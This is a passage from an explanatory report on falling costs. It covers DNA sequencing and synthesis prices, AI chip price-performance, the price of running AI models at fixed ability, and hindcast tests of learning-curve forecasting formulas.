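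At Roche's price of $150 per genome, the machine reads both strands of the DNA and keeps the letters on which they agree. Omics! Omics! reports Nava Whiteford's estimate that reading one strand would cost about $30 per genome. The cost of a genome on the same instrument therefore depends on how many errors a user will accept.

Accuracy also complicates the other comparisons. Illumina (2025) tested Ultima's UG 100 against its own NovaSeq X and found that the NovaSeq X made a sixth as many single-letter errors and far fewer errors in short insertions and deletions. It also noted that Ultima's published accuracy excludes 4.2% of the genome. Illumina has an interest in this result, but the excluded regions are a real difference between the products, and a laboratory that needs them can't treat a $60 genome and a $200 genome as equivalent.

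Long reads, which run to many thousands of letters, have their own prices. They help with repetitive stretches of DNA, where a read of 150 letters may match several places but a long read usually fits only one. In October 2025 the American company PacBio offered early customers long-read genomes at about $300 each, according to Albert's *Everything you need to know from ASHG25* (2025). The offer was for 384 genomes at 20x coverage, and PacBio lowered the cost by letting customers use each sequencing chip several times. Illumina sells a rival called TruPath Genome for $395 per genome, according to Omics! Omics!'s *Illumina Constellation Becomes TruPath Genome* (2026). It recovers some of the same information from short reads by tracking which ones came from the same long molecule.

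### From reagents to the full bill

Laboratory prices give a better idea of the whole cost. The University of Minnesota's genomics centre (UMGC) says the raw reagents for a genome on its UG200 cost $60. Its listed price for a full wafer, which yields 10 to 12 billion reads, is $3,204 for university users and $3,688 for others at the slowest turnaround. At 90 gigabases per genome, this works out to $80 to $96 per genome for university users and $92 to $111 for others, excluding sample preparation.

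Prices on Illumina machines vary more. In spring 2026 Novogene (2026), a commercial service, offered 1,000 gigabases on the largest flow cell at a promotional price of $2,599, or $260 per genome, also without sample preparation. The same promotion works out at $426 per genome on the next smaller flow cell. The University of Wisconsin's sequencing laboratory charges about $550 per genome on that smaller flow cell, based on the per-lane price in the UW Biotechnology Center's *Bio-Tech update*, but this includes advice and support.

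Low prices therefore depend on volume. On Illumina's small MiniSeq, the reagents for 100 gigabases would cost over $23,000, according to albertvilella's price list, *Next-Generation-Sequencing.v1.3.22*. That makes the MiniSeq impractical for sequencing a human genome, but a hospital that has to test a few patients today also has trouble getting the low price on a large machine, because it can't easily fill a flow cell made for 75 genomes.

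The machine's cost per genome also rises when it stands idle. VITARI sells for $689,000 and produces about 30 genomes in 36 hours. If that price is written off over three years, as NHGRI did with its centres' equipment, the machine adds about $31 per genome when it runs constantly and about $126 when it runs a quarter of the time. The largest UG200 costs $1.25 million but can sequence more than 60,000 genomes a year, according to the company's launch announcement (Ultima Genomics). That comes to $7 per genome at full use, but few laboratories have 60,000 samples a year.

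### Competition and Illumina's dominance

The slow decline after 2011 coincided with Illumina's rise. By early 2013 NHGRI's centres had stopped reporting results from the two machines that had competed with Illumina's in 2008. By 2022 Illumina had about 80% of the world market (Genetic Literacy Project, *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code*, 2022). NHGRI recorded what its centres paid, so the series includes any profit margin on Illumina's reagents, and Illumina's own costs may have fallen faster than the curve. This can happen when sellers hold their prices until a competitor forces a cut, as the semiconductor sellers in Henderson's data did.

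Illumina was already dominant when it launched the HiSeq X Ten, which cut costs by two thirds, and the NovaSeq X, which it said would reduce the cost of a genome by about 60% (FirstWord HealthTech, *Illumina edges closer to $100 genome with NovaSeq X rollout*), so a lack of competition did not stop progress. It may have let Illumina choose when to pass on the savings, but nobody outside the company can tell how large that effect was without knowing its production costs.

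Prices since new competitors arrived provide some evidence that competition mattered. In February 2026, while Roche, Element and Ultima were preparing new machines, Illumina (2026) announced that the output of its largest flow cell would rise from 25 to 35 billion reads. If the flow cell's price stays the same, the reagent cost will fall from $200 to $143 per genome. Omics! Omics! plays down the increase because many laboratories already get about that much data from the existing product.

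Illumina had 890 NovaSeq X systems in use at the end of 2025, and it can still charge more than its rivals because switching machines is expensive. A laboratory that has validated a clinical test on one machine must repeat the validation on another, and J.P. Morgan analysts quoted by MedTech Dive call these clinical customers "sticky". Most of Illumina's customers are therefore not paying the lowest price on the market, so a curve based on the lowest prices would exaggerate how fast the typical cost has fallen.

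New entrants also seem to lower prices more slowly after their first cut. Ultima's advertised genome went from $80 to $60 in 20 months, a halving time of four years. The NHGRI series fell at about the same pace before and after its 2015 jump. The steep falls in this record came with a new kind of machine or a new way of running many machines together, and improvement was slow in between.

### Writing DNA

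Writing DNA, or DNA synthesis, means making a strand with a chosen sequence. The standard chemical method adds one letter at a time, and each step fails on some of the strands. If each addition works 99.5% of the time, 37% of the strands reach 200 letters without a fault, but fewer than 1% reach 1,000. Manufacturers therefore make short strands, called oligonucleotides or oligos, and join them into genes. Oligos and genes have separate price records. Carlson collected both, largely by telephoning people in the industry.

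| Year | Oligos, price per base | Genes, price per base |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $0.15 | $4.00 |
| 2006 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 2009 | $0.08 | $0.39 |
| 2014 | $0.06 | $0.15 |
| 2017 | $0.05 | $0.02 |

The price of oligos took almost nine years to halve, while the price of synthetic genes halved every 1.8 years. The price of a 1,000-letter gene fell from $4,000 to $20, but the price of reading DNA fell much faster. By Carlson's figures, writing one letter of a synthetic gene cost 80 times as much as reading one letter in 2003, and about 94,000 times as much in 2014.

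From 2016 a base in a finished gene cost less than a base in an ordinary oligo, because manufacturers had switched to building genes from cheaper oligos made on arrays. The oligos in the table are made in columns, each of which produces a relatively large amount of one sequence. An array makes many different sequences in tiny spots on one surface, using very small volumes of reagent, much as a modern sequencer reads many fragments together. In his latest update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025), Carlson reports that people in the industry put array oligos at anywhere from a thousandth of a cent to a tenth of a cent per base, a hundredfold range that is too wide to be much use for drawing a curve.

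Productivity is even harder to follow. Carlson's update has a recent figure for sequencing, from the UG 100, which can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year. It has no figures for synthesis after 2008, because the companies that write most DNA now build their own machines and don't publish how well those machines perform.

The prices may not reflect costs. Carlson found that synthesis companies had often charged less per base than they spent, some to attract customers for other services and some until they went bankrupt. He warns that prices could rise when companies can no longer afford the losses, or when fewer companies remain. A learning curve fitted to these prices would partly reflect how much of the companies' losses investors were willing to fund.

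The market for synthetic DNA is also small because customers don't need a continuing supply. A phone maker needs new transistors for every phone, but a company that makes a drug in yeast needs the finished gene only once, because the yeast copies it each time it divides. Developing the gene takes many trial versions, but after that the company needs no more synthetic DNA. Carlson estimated that over about ten years the price per base had fallen roughly as fast as the number of bases sold had grown, which left the industry's revenue almost flat. This corresponds to a price elasticity of about 1, or less if demand was also growing for other reasons. The feedback from lower prices to more production and experience is therefore weak. Carlson thought that storing computer data in DNA could change this, since customers would pay for every base they stored.

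Lower prices have not on their own persuaded laboratories that assemble DNA by hand to buy synthetic genes instead. Orders took weeks or months to arrive, and laboratories had to keep paying their staff while they waited. Carlson wrote on synthesis.cc that people in the industry had been predicting for a decade that a low enough price would open up this market, worth about $3 billion.

Carlson also blames a lack of variety. In *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA* (Carlson, 2018), he contrasts sequencing, where several technologies competed, with what he calls a technological monoculture in synthesis. Alternatives have since appeared, including enzymatic synthesis, which uses an enzyme to attach each letter in water instead of harsh solvents. Its developers hope to make longer strands with fewer errors. Other companies have improved how short strands are joined into long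 ones. *Made-to-order DNA goes big* (Seydel, 2025) describes a technology that doubles the length of DNA customers can order.

Gains in length and speed have so far been easier to demonstrate than a lower price. The American company Elegen advertised long synthetic DNA from 7 cents per base pair, in a banner above its copy of the Pharma's Almanac article *What are the biggest roadblocks still standing in the way* (2025). That is more than three times Carlson's figure for genes in 2017. The products differ, and one company's offer is not a market price, but the comparison does not suggest that the steep fall in prices of the mid-2010s has continued.

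## The price record for computing and for running AI models

Computing has a much longer price record than DNA sequencing. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares arithmetic by hand with mechanical calculators, punched-card machines and electronic computers. He found that computing had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Progress was slow until about the Second World War and very fast afterwards.

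The lower figure equals about 41 doublings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists a 2001 estimate by Nordhaus that the instructions per second a dollar buys double every 1.6 years. At that pace, 41 doublings take 65 years, roughly the time from the war to his 2007 paper. The same list includes a doubling time of 2.3 years, from a study that covers the years from 1940 and counts floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) instead of instructions. Over 65 years, the first rate multiplies computing per dollar by 1.7 trillion and the second by about 270 million, so any total for the whole period depends heavily on how computing is measured.

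### Why smaller transistors helped so much, and why they now help less

For about thirty years, each new generation of chips had transistors that were cheaper, faster and less power-hungry, all for the same reason. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. Suppose a chipmaker shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lowers its voltage by the same factor. Then:

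- Twice as many transistors fit on the same area of silicon.
- Each one switches 1.4 times as fast.
- Each one uses half as much power, even at the higher speed.

The chip can do 2.8 times as much work. It gives off no more heat than before, because it has twice as many transistors but each uses half the power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. If the silicon costs about the same to process, buyers get nearly the whole gain as cheaper computing.

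Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor that works at a very low voltage never switches off completely, and the current leaking through it rises steeply as the voltage drops further. If the voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink and speed up, the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. The heat still rises by 40% per generation if the clock speed stays the same. Processor speeds therefore levelled off, far short of the industry's roadmap.

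Transistors kept getting smaller, but a program that ran one step after another no longer became much faster on a new chip. Chipmakers instead used the extra transistors to perform more operations at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, do this with thousands of simple arithmetic circuits. This approach also suits neural networks, because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and that work splits easily into independent parts.

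Faster GPUs have required more electricity and more expensive chips. NVIDIA's fastest data-centre GPU was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Launch prices of the fastest models rose by 23% a year over the same period. Growth in speed per chip therefore overstates how fast computing became cheaper, and price-performance (speed per dollar) is a better measure.

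### The price-performance of AI chips

An earlier study by Epoch AI covered 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and found that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years. For the 26 GPU models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.1 years, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference may only reflect that laboratories had begun to buy better GPUs. Epoch AI considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible.

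That study gave every GPU the same weight, however few people bought it. The group's 2026 estimate instead follows what buyers actually got for their money. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divided it by what they cost:

price-performance = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The data cover 24 types of chip, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the twelve quarterly figures gives growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

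Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to the next generation, Blackwell. The table was calculated for this report from Epoch AI's quarterly data, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Quarter | Average price-performance | Blackwell's share of spending |
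|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Spring 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Spring 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Late 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

The record thus contains one change of generation, which is little evidence for a long-term rate. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. Growth had also slowed by the end of 2025, to about 2% in the final quarter. But a longer comparison supports a similar pace. In 2025 dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, again doubling about every 1.7 years.

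The chip prices are of two kinds. NVIDIA sells to other companies, so its prices include a large profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and for these Epoch AI used what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. On these prices, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar and NVIDIA's GB300 offers 2.3 times, but an outside customer could not have bought a TPU at the price used. If spending shifted from NVIDIA's chips to Google's, average performance per dollar would rise even if neither company's chips had improved.

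Performance here means the peak speed on the specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach. The prices cover the chip or its module, but not the rest of the server, electricity or cooling. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also leaves out electricity and cooling. Because the data count chips when they are sold, they describe new purchases rather than the older mix of chips in use. These purchases grew from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025.

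### Memory lags behind

The peak speed of GPUs has improved much faster than the memory that supplies them with data. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. The per-dollar figures use launch prices not adjusted for inflation, and the per-dollar doubling times were calculated for this report.

| Measure | Doubling time per chip | Growth per dollar, per year | Doubling time per dollar |
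|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers | 1.4 years | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory size | 3.3 years | 9% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 years | 8% | 9.2 years |

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second, often limits how fast language models can write. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. If a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, and the memory delivers 8,000 billion bytes a second, the chip can read the whole model 80 times a second. One user therefore gets at most 80 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

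Companies get around this by serving many users together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each user. But the number of users needed to keep the chip busy keeps rising, because the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth grew 32.5% a year, or 17-fold over a decade. A single price-performance curve doesn't show that computations that can't reuse the data they read have become cheaper by only about 8% a year, and recent rises in memory prices have made that worse.

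### Where the hardware gains came from

AI chips improved partly because transistors got smaller, but also because the chips used larger pieces of silicon, specialised circuits and numbers stored in fewer bits. The following breakdown, calculated for this report, compares NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 with its B200 of 2024. It uses NVIDIA's published specifications and an estimate of 1,600 square millimetres for the B200's silicon area.

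| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More transistors per square millimetre | 5.2 |
| More silicon per package | 2.6 |
| More 16-bit operations per transistor | 7.8 |
| All three together | about 106 |
| Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers | a further 4 |

Moore described a rise in transistor density, which can continue for as long as manufacturers find ways to shrink transistors. Shrinking them no longer makes them much faster, however, and it lowers the cost of computing only if the price of processed silicon rises more slowly than the density.

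Adding silicon makes a chip faster but improves its price-performance much less. Chip-printing machines can expose only a limited area at once, and NVIDIA's largest chips had reached that limit. The company therefore put two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package and connected them so closely that they work as one GPU. Two pieces cost about twice as much as one. Splitting a design into smaller pieces can save money because a defect then spoils less silicon, but NVIDIA's two pieces are each about as large as the machines allow. Packages can keep growing, but their prices and power use will rise too.

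The largest factor in the table came mostly from specialised circuits. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, which multiply two small grids of numbers in a single step. The first version performed 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. This saves most of the circuitry and energy needed to fetch instructions and move numbers. NVIDIA's first GPU with tensor cores had 38% more transistors than its predecessor but six times the peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

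A chipmaker can introduce such circuits only once. Later versions handled larger tables, and NVIDIA also freed space by removing circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI developers mostly don't. These savings shrink as AI circuits take up more of the chip.

Gains from shorter number formats are even more clearly limited. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and each halving usually doubles the speed because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision surprisingly well. But a 4-bit format can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit, which can take just two values. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that these gains can continue. They criticise "Huang's law", a claim of very fast GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for comparing old chips at 16 bits with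 new ones at 4. They estimate that this comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

Epoch AI largely avoids the problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. If halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, the product stays the same. The GB300 may be an exception. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the closely related B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers but only 4,500 trillion on 8-bit ones. Multiplying these speeds by the number of bits gives 56,000 and 36,000. If Epoch AI used the 4-bit speed, customers who need 8-bit numbers get about a third less performance than its index implies.

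### The price of a fixed level of ability

Most people who use AI pay a company to run a model, usually at a price per million tokens, rather than buying chips themselves. Prices per token are hard to compare over time because the models keep changing, so researchers often use the fixed-ability price, which is the price of running a model that reaches a given score on a given test. This price has fallen much faster than the price of computing.

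In 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token for matching leading models' scores on six tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the cheapest model that could match GPT-4's score in March 2023 was GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens. By May 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash exceeded that score for $0.13 per million tokens. The fitted trend for this score is a 40-fold fall in price per year, and the trends for all the scores tracked range from 9-fold to 900-fold per year.

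The 900-fold figure needs care because no price in the data fell that much in a year. The steepest trend is the price of matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, which fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 that December. The 900-fold figure comes from fitting a line through four models and extending it to twelve months.

In *The Price of Progress* (2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. They took each model's price from archived copies of a price-comparison site, from April 2024 to November 2025, always using the cheapest provider. They then multiplied that price by the number of tokens the model had used to complete a whole test, because newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of steps before answering and can be expensive per answer even when their price per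 token is low.

Their regression has the form

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ · t

Here s is the model's score as a fraction and t is the date in years. The transformation of s accounts for improvement getting harder near a perfect score, so going from 90% to 93% counts about as much as going from 50% to 60%. The coefficient β₂ measures how cost changes over time at a fixed score, and e^(−β₂) is the factor by which the cost falls each year. Gundlach and colleagues left out of their main estimates any model that was both more expensive and less accurate than an earlier one, since few buyers would choose it.

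| Test | Yearly fall, all models | Yearly fall, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | too few models |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. The interval for software repairs includes the possibility that prices did not fall, because only 13 prices were available. When Gundlach and colleagues included the uncompetitive models, the estimates dropped to 3.8-fold for science, 7.0-fold for mathematics and 1.6-fold for software.

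They give three reasons why Cottier and colleagues found larger falls. The earlier study used the price per token instead of the cost of the whole test, included the unusual first years of the market, and fitted each trend to far fewer models. The first reason probably explains only part of the gap. In a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words, Epoch AI reports that it recalculated six of its trends using the cost of whole tests and got similar results. In the trend that changed most, the yearly fall was 200-fold instead of 400-fold.

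Both studies also found that prices fell fastest for the highest scores. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An ability that only one company can offer is expensive at first, so its price can fall a long way once others catch up.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

The price of running a model of a given ability falls faster than the price of hardware because developers also find ways to get the same answers with less computing. They can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or train it on better data. They can also divide a model into parts and use only a few of them for each token (mixture of experts).

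Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits. To separate this from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. A fall in the price of these models therefore probably comes from cheaper hardware or better algorithms. The extra fall in price across all models then gives a rough measure of growing competition.

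| Contribution to the yearly fall | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| More competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Product | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The first two rows are Gundlach and colleagues' figures. The third is this report's own calculation, the fall for all models divided by the fall for open-weight models. Algorithms contribute nearly the same amount on both tests, but the contribution of competition differs greatly.

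"Algorithms" here means whatever remains after dividing the fall in price for open-weight models by the improvement in hardware. It includes better training data and more efficient software for running the models, as well as any error in the hardware figure. That figure may be wrong, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, while the title of the page they cite gives 30% as the improvement in performance per dollar, a factor of only 1.3. Algorithms would contribute a factor of about 3.6 if hardware improves by 1.3, and about 3.1 if it improves by Epoch AI's latest figure of 1.49, which is more than hardware contributes in both cases.

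The choice of models matters more. If uncompetitive open-weight models are included, the yearly fall in price for science questions shrinks to 1.2-fold, less than would be expected from better hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models had other goals, such as speed or abilities that the tests don't measure. The threefold figure is therefore an estimate for the models that give the best value on a particular test.

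Tests may also overstate the ability of cheap models. Epoch AI warned in February 2026 that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on tests and are more brittle elsewhere, so some of the fall in price may be an artefact of how researchers measure ability. Epoch AI also expects that models below a certain size will be unable to handle varied tasks on their own.

### Estimates from late 2026

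The most recent estimates vary even more widely. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which means it has halved every 3.2 months. The cost of sequencing a DNA base took just under four months to halve, even in the four years when it fell fastest.

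The fall slows as an ability gets older. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put it at 75-fold a year when a score is first reached and 4.7-fold two years later. This pattern helps to explain the spread among the earlier studies, since a short record that begins with a new record score captures mostly the steep part. Roodman and Bye's own leading example is of this kind. OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 less than 18 months later. (They date o3 to January 2025, when only the smaller o3-mini came out. The full model followed in April, so the fall may have been even faster.)

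Two other studies follow the whole market instead of the cheapest model for each score and find a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with an ability scale based on scores from 64 tests. It finds that the price per token at constant ability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar method but gives more weight to heavily used models and adjusts for features such as speed. It estimates a decline of 71% a year.

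| Study | Price measured | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Cottier and colleagues) | Cheapest token price for a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold | 1 to 4 months |
| Roodman | Cheapest cost of reaching a fixed score | 13-fold | 3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of completing a test with a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Market price per token, weighted by use | 3.4-fold | 7 months |
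| Zhu | Market price per token, unweighted | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Most of the difference comes from how the studies value an improvement in ability. In Zhu's data, the average list price rose slightly over the eighteen months, while the average ability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations. Zhu values this gain by how much more sellers charge for better models at any one time. A model one standard deviation better typically costs only about 75% more, so a large improvement counts as a modest fall in price. Roodman measures only the lowest price at which someone can now buy an old level of performance, regardless of what better models sell for.

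The fixed-ability price is more useful to someone who wants to automate a particular task and knows what score is good enough, while Zhu's index better suits a statistician who wants to adjust national accounts for price changes across the whole market. The index also depends on how models are weighted. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a simpler version of it fell almost 7-fold a year when every model counted equally and more than 20-fold when heavily used models counted for more.

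Zhu found no further fall between January and July 2026, though seven months is a short time in a market where prices fall in steps. Half of the decline in the index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The price of a model already on sale fell by only 7% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that the prices of two popular models rose when their sellers ended introductory offers. As with DNA sequencing machines, buyers get most of the savings by switching to a newer product.

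Zhu also could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. But the data for that part are too weak to refute Roodman's estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data and use token counts from the summer of 2026 for earlier months too.

These figures may overstate the fall in costs, because they are prices, and AI companies may sell below cost to win customers, as some makers of synthetic DNA have done. List prices also omit discounts for large customers, and if those discounts have grown, the prices these customers pay have fallen faster than list prices. Open-weight models offer the best test of whether subsidies explain the decline, because a company that runs someone else's model has less reason to sell at a loss. Prices for these models also fell more than 4-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates, so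 subsidies probably don't explain most of the decline.

### The rising cost of the best models

The best available performance has become more expensive, even as each level of ability has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. These trends rest on only five to seven record-holders per test, so the exact rates are uncertain. Costs rose because new records required larger models and much longer reasoning. If a given answer becomes ten times cheaper to compute, but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much work, the better answer costs ten times as much as the previous best did.

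In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose roughly half as fast at a constant cost per test as they did when spending was allowed to rise. The difference was much smaller in mathematics and software, perhaps because developers improved those skills through extra training, which does not directly make a model more expensive to run.

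## Tests of the curves as forecasts across many technologies

DNA sequencing and computing provide only two price records, too few to show whether learning curves can forecast prices. Researchers have therefore tested the curves on dozens of products using hindcasts. In a hindcast, the researcher applies a forecasting rule using only data up to a past date, then compares its predictions with what happened next. This is a stricter test than fitting a line to a complete record, because a formula flexible enough to fit any past data can still predict badly.

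### Six formulas and 62 products

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly costs and production for 62 products in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other fields, with records of 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas that economists and engineers had proposed.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Performance in hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
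| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore (generalised) | The date | Nearly as good, slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Current yearly output | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative production and yearly output | Worse over long periods |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and the date | Large, erratic errors |

For each year in a record, Nagy and colleagues fitted every formula to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. They measured errors in logarithms, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted the same as a forecast of half the true cost.

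Nordhaus's formula fit past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The formula uses both cumulative production and the date, which usually increase together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate from a short record. Goddard's formula, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale alone, did not forecast much worse than Wright's. Output rarely fell much in these records, so they provide little evidence about whether costs rise again when a plant shrinks.

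Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between products as between formulas. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Errors also grew with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of 2 (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about 5 (0.4 to 11 cents). These are typical errors, so the true cost could easily lie outside the range.

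### How far a forecast can miss

Nagy and colleagues' method treats every departure from the trend line as temporary. Solar prices were above their trend in 2009, so the forecast for the following year dropped sharply to get back to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead let each shock change the level of costs for good. They describe cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K, the volatility. The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average past change.

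Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and the estimated trend may be wrong, which matters more the further ahead one looks. If the record contains m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

E² = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record.

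Farmer and Lafond tested this formula on 53 products with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The likely reason is that bad years tend to follow bad years, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. They allow for this with a correlation parameter of 0.63, which multiplies the expected squared error by about 1.9 over long horizons.

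Their main example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The record gave 33 yearly changes, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead and takes four steps, calculated here with the approximate factor of 1.9:

1. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15.
2. The term in brackets is 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8.
3. The expected squared error is 0.15² × 1.9 × 25.8 = 1.10, so the standard error is 1.05.
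4. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way. In logarithms that is 2.06, a factor of about 7.8.

The forecast price is therefore between 2 cents and $1.17 per watt, most likely near 15 cents. The chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 is about 5%, which matches Farmer and Lafond's figure.

The width of this range depends on the correlation parameter, which Farmer and Lafond chose to match the errors they observed. Estimating it from each product's own record gave an average of only about 0.25, which would lower the top of the solar range to about 90 cents. They rejected the lower value because the actual errors were larger than it would predict, but most of the records are too short to show which value is right.

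Farmer and Lafond also found that costs that fall faster tend to be more volatile. The table shows ten-year forecasts for four of their products, calculated with the same steps and starting from a cost of $100 today.

| Product | Yearly changes on record | μ | K | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | 39 | −0.02 | 0.08 | $82 | $38 to $176 |
| Solar panels | 33 | −0.10 | 0.15 | $37 | $9 to $159 |
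| Transistors | 37 | −0.50 | 0.24 | $0.67 | $0.07 to $6.80 |
| DNA sequencing | 12 | −0.84 | 0.83 | $0.02 | Under $0.00001 to $330 |

Transistors have the most useful forecast of the four. The top of the range is 100 times the bottom, but even the top is a 93% fall, because the trend is strong compared with the volatility. The range for sequencing is so wide that it rules out almost nothing, because the record was short and the switch from capillaries to machines that read many fragments at once made the yearly changes very uneven. A straight line through the same data would not have shown this uncertainty.

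Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer histories, up to the longest they tested in detail (16 yearly changes), so forecasters had no reason to discard older data. Progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted in forecasts of more than 11 years, although few products have records long enough to test this.

### Why production figures add so little

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for Wright's law with 51 products. In their model the yearly change in log cost is proportional to the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a random shock. The expected squared error, before any allowance for correlated shocks, is

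E² = σ² · (τ + (τ²/m) · r_f² / (r_p² + s²))

Here σ is the volatility that remains after accounting for production, r_p and r_f are the average past and future growth rates of cumulative production, and s is the standard deviation of its past growth rate. If growth never varies, s is zero, r_f equals r_p, and the formula becomes Farmer and Lafond's.

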